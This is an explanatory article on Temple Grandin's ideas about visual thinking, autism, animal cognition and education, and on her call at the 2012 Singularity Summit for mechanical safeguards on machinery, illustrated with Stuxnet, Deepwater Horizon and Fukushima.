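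Larger studies support the distinction. In *Spatial and Object Visualization Cognitive Styles*, researchers surveyed 3,839 people online and tested 196 of them in a laboratory. People who preferred spatial visualization were better at mental rotation and at navigating a virtual maze, and those who preferred object visualization did better on a difficult picture-recognition test. Science majors leaned toward the spatial style, and people with visual arts experience toward the object style. Borst and Kosslyn (2010) mention a similar split between scientists and artists, but caution that such questionnaires rely on self-reports.

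Grandin goes further than this evidence when she suggests that a person with superior skills of both kinds would be "a supergenius." She cites a group of students among whom no one excelled at both. In the online survey, the two preferences were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. But the survey measured preference, not skill, and *Trade-off in object versus spatial visualization abilities* (2010) cites studies in which people skilled at one tended to be weaker at the other, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.44 in size. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people, so people who are good at both should be somewhat uncommon but not extremely rare.

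In *Visual Thinking*, which she wrote with Betsy Lerner, Grandin applies the distinction to everyone. She argues that schools and employers favor verbal thinkers and waste the talents of both kinds of visualizer. Rowe (2023) writes in *From the Page* that the book offers new ways to teach, raise and employ visual thinkers.

To estimate how many people are visual thinkers, Grandin cites the psychologist Linda Silverman, whose team studied 750 schoolchildren and classed about a third as strongly visual-spatial, a quarter as strongly verbal and the rest as a mixture. But Silverman's visual-spatial category does not separate object visualizers from spatial visualizers. Her 18-question checklist also includes bad spelling, slow handwriting and a dislike of public speaking, none of which directly measures how someone thinks.

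### Do autistic people think in pictures?

Research on students and the general public can show that object and spatial visualizers exist, but not that autistic people are more likely to be either. Studies that compare autistic and non-autistic people give mixed results.

*Thinking in pictures in everyday life situations among autistic adults* (Bled, Guillon and colleagues, 2021) provides the best support for Grandin's original idea. The researchers gave an online questionnaire to 39 autistic adults and 80 others. Seven questions asked whether people used images, words or both for everyday tasks such as planning a day or making a decision. The autistic group reported using images more, and more of them described their mental images as detailed. Asked what came to mind when they heard the name of a city they knew, the autistic participants most often used the word "image," while the others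 wrote more about the city, memories and places.

Bled and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar findings. In one, three adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum, wrote down what was in their minds whenever a beeper went off. All three reported mostly or only images. In the other, participants with Asperger syndrome reported images at 40 percent of the prompts, compared with 19 percent for the control group.

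A much larger study by Taylor, Sumner and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the association between mental imagery, sensory sensitivity, and autistic traits*, had a different result. They asked British adults to imagine scenes, such as a landscape with a lake, and rate how vivid each image was. Those with an autism diagnosis reported fainter images on average and were about three times as likely to score in the range for aphantasia, meaning little or no visual imagery.

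| | Autistic adults | Non-autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use of images, median score out of 14 (Bled) | 10 | 8 |
| Described their mental images as detailed (Bled) | 66.7% | 43.8% |
| Vividness of images, average on a scale from 16 to 80 (Taylor) | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Little or no imagery (Taylor) | 46 of 254 | 15 of 256 |
| Extremely vivid imagery (Taylor) | 9 of 254 | 7 of 256 |

The two studies measured different things, and a person can often rely on images without finding them vivid. That does not explain why the autistic group in the first study also reported more detail, but differences between the samples may. Bled and colleagues recruited partly through autism associations and forums, where many people have probably heard the phrase "thinking in pictures," and they dropped the 32 otherwise eligible autistic respondents who did not finish. Taylor and colleagues used a general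 recruitment website and had more than four times as many participants, so their averages deserve more weight.

Together, the studies fit Grandin's revised view better than her original one. Some autistic people think mainly in pictures, as she does, and others rely on words, as *Alexithymia, Inner Thinking Patterns, and Perceptions of Mental Health Therapy Strategies* also notes. A substantial minority can barely form a mental picture.

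Grandin also cites research on perception, including a study in which autistic people did better than others at assembling colored blocks into patterns, whatever their age and general ability. This supports her claim about attention to detail, but noticing visible details is a different skill from imagining them.

Grandin treats a scan of her own brain as "proof positive" that she is a visual thinker. Walter Schneider of the University of Pittsburgh found that her visual circuits were 400 percent larger than those of the people he compared her with. But this finding comes from one brain, and researchers would have to scan many people who think in different ways to link the size of these circuits to thinking in pictures.

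### Animals and savants

In *Animals in Translation* (2005), Grandin and Catherine Johnson extend the argument about details to animals. Their central claim is that animals and autistic people both take in details that most people's brains filter out before they reach consciousness. Grandin had long seen that cattle balk at small things such as a dangling chain, and thought she noticed these things for the same reason the cattle did.

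The boldest version concerns savants, people with an outstanding skill far above their general ability. In *Some animal behavior is similar to autistic savants*, an excerpt from the book, Grandin and Johnson wrote, "Animal genius is probably the same thing as autistic savantry." One of their reasons was memory. Some autistic people memorize whole train schedules, and a bird called Clark's nutcracker remembers where it has hidden some 30,000 pine seeds.

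Grandin and Johnson also drew on a theory by Allan Snyder and D. J. Mitchell that savants have conscious access to raw sensory information. On this theory, most people draw their concept of a dog, while a savant draws the lines and textures in view. Snyder had found that people made more detailed drawings while he disrupted the front of the brain with magnetic pulses. Some patients also became artists as dementia damaged their frontal and temporal lobes. Since animals have smaller frontal lobes than people, Grandin and Johnson inferred that animals perceive the world in this raw way too.

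Three years later, Snyder himself was among the critics. In *Are Animals Autistic Savants?* (2008), Vallortigara, Snyder and colleagues praised Grandin's insight into autism and animal welfare but rejected her comparison of animals to autistic savants. They argued that savants' skills come with weaknesses elsewhere, while the nutcracker has an excellent spatial memory and seems to do as well as other birds at other tasks. They admitted that nobody had checked whether this memory comes with a less obvious weakness elsewhere in the bird's brain.

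They also denied that animals see details at the expense of the whole. Psychologists test this with a large letter made of small ones, such as an H made of S's. People usually identify the large letter faster. Pigeons and monkeys had seemed to favor the small shapes, but later experiments showed that pigeons learn the overall shape first with some displays.

Animals also sort what they see into categories. A chick using the left side of its brain pecks at grain and avoids the pebbles scattered among it, but when it uses the right side, it pecks at both, treating each one as something new. The human brain has a similar division of labor, so Vallortigara and colleagues saw no clear line between people and animals.

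Grandin replied in the journal that she thought the disagreement came from the word "details." She argued that animals have no verbal language, so they must store memories as pictures, sounds and other sensations, which hold more detail than words. She now gave the lack of verbal language as the main similarity between animals' thinking and her own. She also proposed an experiment in which birds would learn to peck a lever when a light came on, and then the signal would change to a sound. She predicted that birds with savant-like memories would need more trials to switch.

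The prediction was good because it could have proved her wrong. But her reply defended a weaker claim than the book had made. An animal can think without words and still group things into categories, as the chicks do. The comparison also doesn't fit autistic people who think in words. Savants are also a minority. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* puts the share of autistic people with exceptional abilities at 10 to 30 percent.

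The critics drew their evidence mostly from birds and did not dispute that cattle stop at shadows and chains. Grandin's practical advice is based on watching cattle, so it does not depend on the theory. She also revised the theory in *Visual Thinking* (2022). She had once credited her connection with cattle to autism, particularly a shared fear response, but she now attributed her ability to notice details like shadows and chains to both autism and visual thinking.

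*Animals Make Us Human* (2009), also with Johnson, argues that animals need a good emotional life as well as physical health. It bases its advice on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's work on emotional circuits that mammals share, rather than on the comparison with autism. It advises keepers to avoid setting off fear, rage and the panic of separation, and to give animals chances to explore and play. Scientists disagree about whether activity in these circuits amounts to conscious feeling, but researchers can test many of the recommendations by observing what animals seek out and avoid, much as Grandin did when she compared pigs with and without straw.

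### School, work and the argument over prevention

Grandin wants autistic children to start learning early and to keep doing hands-on activities. On her website, Grandin (2022) recommends at least 20 hours a week of one-to-one teaching for young autistic children, including games that require taking turns. She tells parents that doing nothing is the worst choice, and suggests recruiting grandmothers or students if no services are available. She also wants limits on video games, and thinks schools were wrong to drop art, woodworking, sewing and cooking, because children who make things learn to correct mistakes. She was still advocating hands-on learning in July 2026.

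She also wants teenagers to work before they leave school. At 13 she sewed hems for a seamstress, and at 15 she looked after nine horses. In her career she met many welders, machinery designers and drafters who she believes were autistic but undiagnosed, and she thinks similar jobs would suit many autistic people now. Her advice suits some autistic people much better than others, and she warns that most of her tips on behavior are for children who can speak.

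Many autistic adults object to applied behavior analysis (ABA), a therapy that teaches skills in small steps and rewards the behavior the therapist wants. Grandin partly agrees. She calls ABA "really bad" when therapists force a child into painful sensory overload or demand rigid compliance that stifles an older child's creativity. But she still considers flexible ABA one useful method among several.

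Grandin thinks the autism diagnosis has become too broad. In 2013 American psychiatrists merged Asperger syndrome and related diagnoses into a single autism spectrum disorder. In a 2022 interview she questioned whether people who cannot dress themselves belong in the same category as people with mild autism who work in Silicon Valley. She acknowledged that a diagnosis can help people understand problems in their relationships. But her own account of autism makes a narrower definition hard to draw. In Slashdot's *Interviews* she compared its genetics to a music mixing board, with no sharp line between normal and abnormal. She said a little of the trait may help with math or art, but too much is a severe handicap.

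Her most disputed statement reflects the same view. In *Thinking in Pictures* she wrote that in an ideal world scientists would "prevent the most severe forms of autism but allow" milder ones to survive. Autistic advocates accused her of favoring eugenics, the attempt to control which kinds of people are born. Their objection rests on an argument that the autistic activist Jim Sinclair made to parents in 1993. He said that autism shapes everything about how a person experiences the world, so wishing a child did not have it means wishing for a different child.

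Grandin said in March 2022 that she is "totally against eugenics" and does not want a cure for herself. She said eliminating autism would mean no future Einsteins or Michelangelos. She favors measures that might make autism less severe, such as getting enough vitamins during pregnancy and training parents to engage socially with babies who show early signs. She cited a Finnish study that linked vitamin D deficiency in pregnancy to autism, but that link does not show that supplements would make autism less severe.

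Her answer rules out choosing who is born, which meets the most serious charge, since helping a baby learn to communicate does not replace one child with another. But she did not withdraw the hope of preventing severe autism. Her point about Einstein defends autistic people by what the most gifted might achieve, so it does not defend the people her original sentence was about, who will never invent anything or hold a job.

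## How did she come to speak to technology audiences, and what did she tell them?

Grandin reached technology audiences through her fame as a speaker on autism. The blog post *Temple Grandin* (2010) quotes an account of her first talk at an Autism Society of America conference, in the 1980s, when people stood at least three deep to hear her. She told them that being extremely sensitive to sound was "like being tied to the rail and the train's coming." Other autism groups soon wanted her to speak, and her books later led to interviews on national television.

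She became far more widely known in 2010. In February the cable channel HBO broadcast *Temple Grandin*, a film about her youth and early career, with Claire Danes in the title role. It won several Emmy awards and a Golden Globe, according to Sounds True's *Inside the Mind of Temple Grandin*. In TED's *The hidden gifts of visual thinking with Temple Grandin*, she said the film shows exactly how her mind works, which is by associating one picture with another.

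The same month, she spoke at TED, a conference on technology and ideas that puts its talks online for free. In *The world needs all kinds of minds* (Grandin, 2010), she described how she thinks and argued that society needs autistic people's abilities. The talk has had nearly seven million views on TED's site. Time magazine then put her on its 2010 list of the world's 100 most influential people, as one of 25 "Heroes," according to her website.

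Technology companies and laboratories also invited her. In January 2014 Google published *The Autistic Brain* (2014), a talk she had given there. She gave a talk with the same title at Microsoft Research. In March 2015 she appeared at the MIT Media Lab with the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, in *MLTalks* (2015). She later returned to Google to discuss *Visual Thinking*.

### Autistic traits among engineers

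Grandin told these audiences that many of them probably shared some of her traits. At TED she said she felt at home because "there's a lot of autism genetics here," and the audience applauded. At Google she said that without those traits the company would have no new employees, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

She has also estimated how common autism is in Silicon Valley. In a 2016 lecture at Kansas State University, she said the autism spectrum included half the "geeks" there. In a 2021 interview, TD's *Straight Talk Temple Grandin Transcript*, she guessed that 25 percent of programmers at Silicon Valley companies were at the mild end of the spectrum. That lower figure is about 22 times the rate of diagnosis among American children, which Google's description of her 2014 talk gave as one in 88. She was probably counting many people with some autistic traits who would not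 qualify for a diagnosis.

Research supports a weaker version of the claim. Roelfsema, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2012) asked schools in three Dutch regions how many of their pupils had an autism diagnosis. The rate was 2.3 percent in Eindhoven, a center of the technology industry, compared with 0.8 percent in Haarlem and 0.6 percent in Utrecht. Parents who work in technology may more often carry genes that contribute to autism, but schools and doctors in Eindhoven may also have been quicker to notice it. The study did not examine the parents.

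### The Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit, which began in 2006, was an annual conference on artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The name refers to the hypothetical creation of intelligence greater than any human's, according to io9's *Vernor Vinge and Temple Grandin to speak at Singularity Summit 2012*.

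Grandin gave the first full talk of the 2012 meeting, "How Different People Think Differently," in San Francisco on October 13. The other speakers included Kurzweil, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

The journalist Wendy Grossman described the talk in her column, *Finding the gorilla* (2012), and the technology blogger Brian Wang published notes on it. Grandin told the audience they were "going to need my kind of mind" on some of their projects. She thought mathematical and verbal thinkers had taken over, and that visual thinkers were better at noticing details and connecting them. Wang's notes also cover education and Wall Street.

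She also predicted that "a really smart machine will think like an animal." She gave the example that a person on horseback often looks to an animal like a completely different thing from a person on foot. This matched the view she had defended in print four years earlier, that animals store what they see and hear without words. Grossman agreed about the horse but doubted the prediction, because animals depend on their senses in a way that machines do not. AI has since developed differently than Grandin expected. The most capable systems learned largely from written language, although many can now process images too.

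### Safeguards that software cannot override

Grandin's main recommendation was physical safeguards on dangerous machinery, so that someone who hacks the controls cannot cause a disaster. The examples in Wang's notes are the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, BP's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

A speed governor shows how such a safeguard works. On an old steam engine, the governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which spin as the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and lift a collar, which partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

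Some steam turbines also have a mechanical emergency device, a small bolt that a spring holds inside the spinning shaft. Holding the bolt in place takes a force of mω²r, where m is the bolt's mass, ω is the speed of rotation and r is the distance from the center of the shaft to the bolt's center of mass. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the force. Above a speed of √(F/(mr)), where F is the spring's force, the spring can no longer hold the bolt, which moves outward, hits a lever and shuts off the steam. Engineers typically choose the bolt and spring so that this happens about 10 percent above normal speed.

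None of this requires a computer. A hacker could order the turbine to run faster, but no command can change the mass of the bolt or the stiffness of the spring. The turbine would still shut down at the same speed unless someone went to the plant and altered the device by hand.

Iran's centrifuges had no such protection against Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. These centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate types of uranium. Stuxnet was designed to raise their speed from about 1,064 turns a second to 1,410, which would increase the stress on the spinning parts by about three quarters. A limiter set 10 percent above normal would have acted at about 1,170. But Stuxnet also slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop, which can damage them too, and a device that only limits top speed would not have prevented that. Fitting a mechanical limiter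 would also be much harder on a centrifuge than on a steam turbine.

The BP example shows that physical safeguards can fail too. BP was leasing the Deepwater Horizon rig when an explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010. The rig had a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed with blades designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Investigators found that the blades could not cut the pipe properly because it had buckled. Grandin had seen simpler failures of this kind in slaughter plants, where stunning guns often misfired because nobody maintained them.

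Grandin addressed AI safety in this talk, but only as an engineering problem. Grossman reports that she spoke "passionately" about putting mechanical overrides in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Grossman compared her to Peter G. Neumann, a computer scientist who often complained that the industry kept repeating old security mistakes. Grossman does not report Grandin saying when such AI might arrive or whether it might develop goals that conflict with people's.

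Her recommendation is easiest to apply where AI controls a machine. A governor can protect a turbine from a bad command from a person or an AI because engineers know in advance which speeds are dangerous. An equivalent is harder to build for an AI that writes software or persuades people, since no single physical measurement shows when its actions become harmful. A switch could cut the power to its computers, but that would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

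### Fukushima

Grandin had used the Fukushima example before the Summit. In May 2012 she gave a speech of less than four minutes to graduates of Franklin Pierce, her old college. She told them she would not have put a nuclear plant's emergency generators in the basement, according to Hoard's Dairyman (2012). She later gave a fuller version in *Temple Grandin on the kinds of minds science desperately needs*. She said there that a mathematical thinker does not see the water coming into the basement and flooding the electrical equipment, and added that she was "not talking nuclear science here."

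Her description of the accident is broadly right. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, so the plant still needed electricity to cool it. The emergency generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 14 to 15 meters high reached the site, where the ground around the four worst-hit reactors was 10 meters above sea level. Water flooded the basements, which held most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. The cooling systems failed over the next few days, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

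Moving the generators upstairs would not have been enough. Two of them, at ground level in another building, escaped serious flooding but could not supply the reactors because the electrical panels they fed were under water. Most of the others needed seawater for cooling, and the tsunami knocked out the pumps that provided it. The best evidence for Grandin's point is the two newest reactors, on slightly higher ground. One air-cooled generator there kept working, along with its electrical panels, and operators used it to bring both reactors safely under control.

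She also claims that the plant's engineers missed a danger that an object visualizer would have seen. Official inquiries found that people at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and at the regulator knew about it. Japan's parliamentary commission, which called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster," reported in July 2012 that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked a professional society to study the method, but they built no new defenses in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the result only four days before the disaster.

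So calculation had produced the right warning, and TEPCO failed to act on it. An object visualizer there might have argued more forcefully for watertight doors, but would have needed to persuade the same managers. Tohoku Electric had taken the threat more seriously, building its Onagawa plant nearly 15 meters above sea level, partly because of records of past tsunamis. The plant was closer to the center of the earthquake and faced a tsunami about 13 meters high, but its reactors shut down safely.

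Grandin's argument is stronger for the original design in the 1960s, when the engineers planned for a tsunami of only about 3 meters. Even with that forecast, they could have asked what would happen if water got into the basement for any reason, such as a burst pipe. Picturing the room full of water raises that question, and they might then have waterproofed the room or put some of the equipment elsewhere.

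In Grossman's account, Grandin also said the generators were below a plaque, 30 feet up on the seawall, warning that water could rise that high. This may be a garbled version of a true story about old stones in some villages farther north, such as Aneyoshi, that warn people not to build homes below them.

A flaw is also easy to identify after a disaster has exposed it. Researchers could test Grandin's claim by giving plans with hidden hazards to object visualizers, spatial visualizers and verbal thinkers, and counting the hazards each group finds. Studies show that object visualizers are good at recognizing unclear pictures, which is a different skill from finding hazards. Grossman wondered how they would do in a well-known experiment in which people count the passes in a basketball video, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. She thought visual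 thinkers might do better because they notice details, or worse because the counting might absorb them more.

### From Fukushima to the classroom

Grandin turned the example into a general rule about teams. In *The Secret Gifts of Visual Thinking*, she told Nordell that engineers calculate risk while she sees it. In slides for the American Animal Hospital Association (AAHA), she added that verbal thinkers discuss it. She said large food plants need people who think in different ways, with object visualizers laying out the building and inventing specialized machines. Her grandfather helped invent an aircraft autopilot through a similar partnership between a visual thinker and a mathematical engineer. She thought the two also needed a verbal thinker, such as a lawyer who could have stopped others from stealing the invention.

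In a chapter of *Visual Thinking* on preventing disasters, she discusses Fukushima and Boeing's 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The sensor has a small vane on the outside of the plane, and anyone who pictured it breaking might have asked what the software would do next.

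The second crash also shows a limit of mechanical overrides. The pilots cut the electric power that the software was using to move the tail, which left them with only a hand wheel to move it. At the speed they were flying, the force of the air probably made the wheel too hard to turn.

Grandin blames schools for the shortage of object visualizers in engineering. In her 2022 TED interview, she said mathematical pattern thinkers do well in technical courses, while students like her fail algebra and drop out. She doubted that she could graduate from high school in California today. According to her AAHA slides, 60 percent of community college students need remedial math and 30 percent need remedial English. Those figures suggest that math requirements hold many students back, but they don't show how many of those students are object visualizers, because many people struggle with algebra for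 reasons unrelated to how they think, such as poor teaching.

### What she has said about AI since

Grandin has long used computers to explain her mind. In her 2010 TED talk, she said it "works like Google for images." She has since compared her thinking with image-recognition software, which learns to identify a type of object from many examples. In her essay for Smithsonian magazine, she wrote that she forms her idea of a church steeple by putting many examples into a mental file with that label.

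Norvig described an early system of this kind at the same Summit. According to *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) and Grossman, Google's computers had sorted images from YouTube videos into groups, including one for cats, without anyone telling them what to look for. The comparison describes learning from examples well, but it does not show that the software and Grandin's brain work the same way. Grossman noted that the computers did not necessarily pick out the patterns a person would.

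Neither this comparison nor her call for mechanical overrides implies a view on whether advanced AI threatens humanity or how governments should regulate it. In 2026 she was still making her case about education, telling the Boston Globe, "I'm very concerned we're screening out our visual thinkers" (Gokee, 2026, *You need both kinds of minds*). Her July talk in West Virginia, which the News and Sentinel covered, was also about education.
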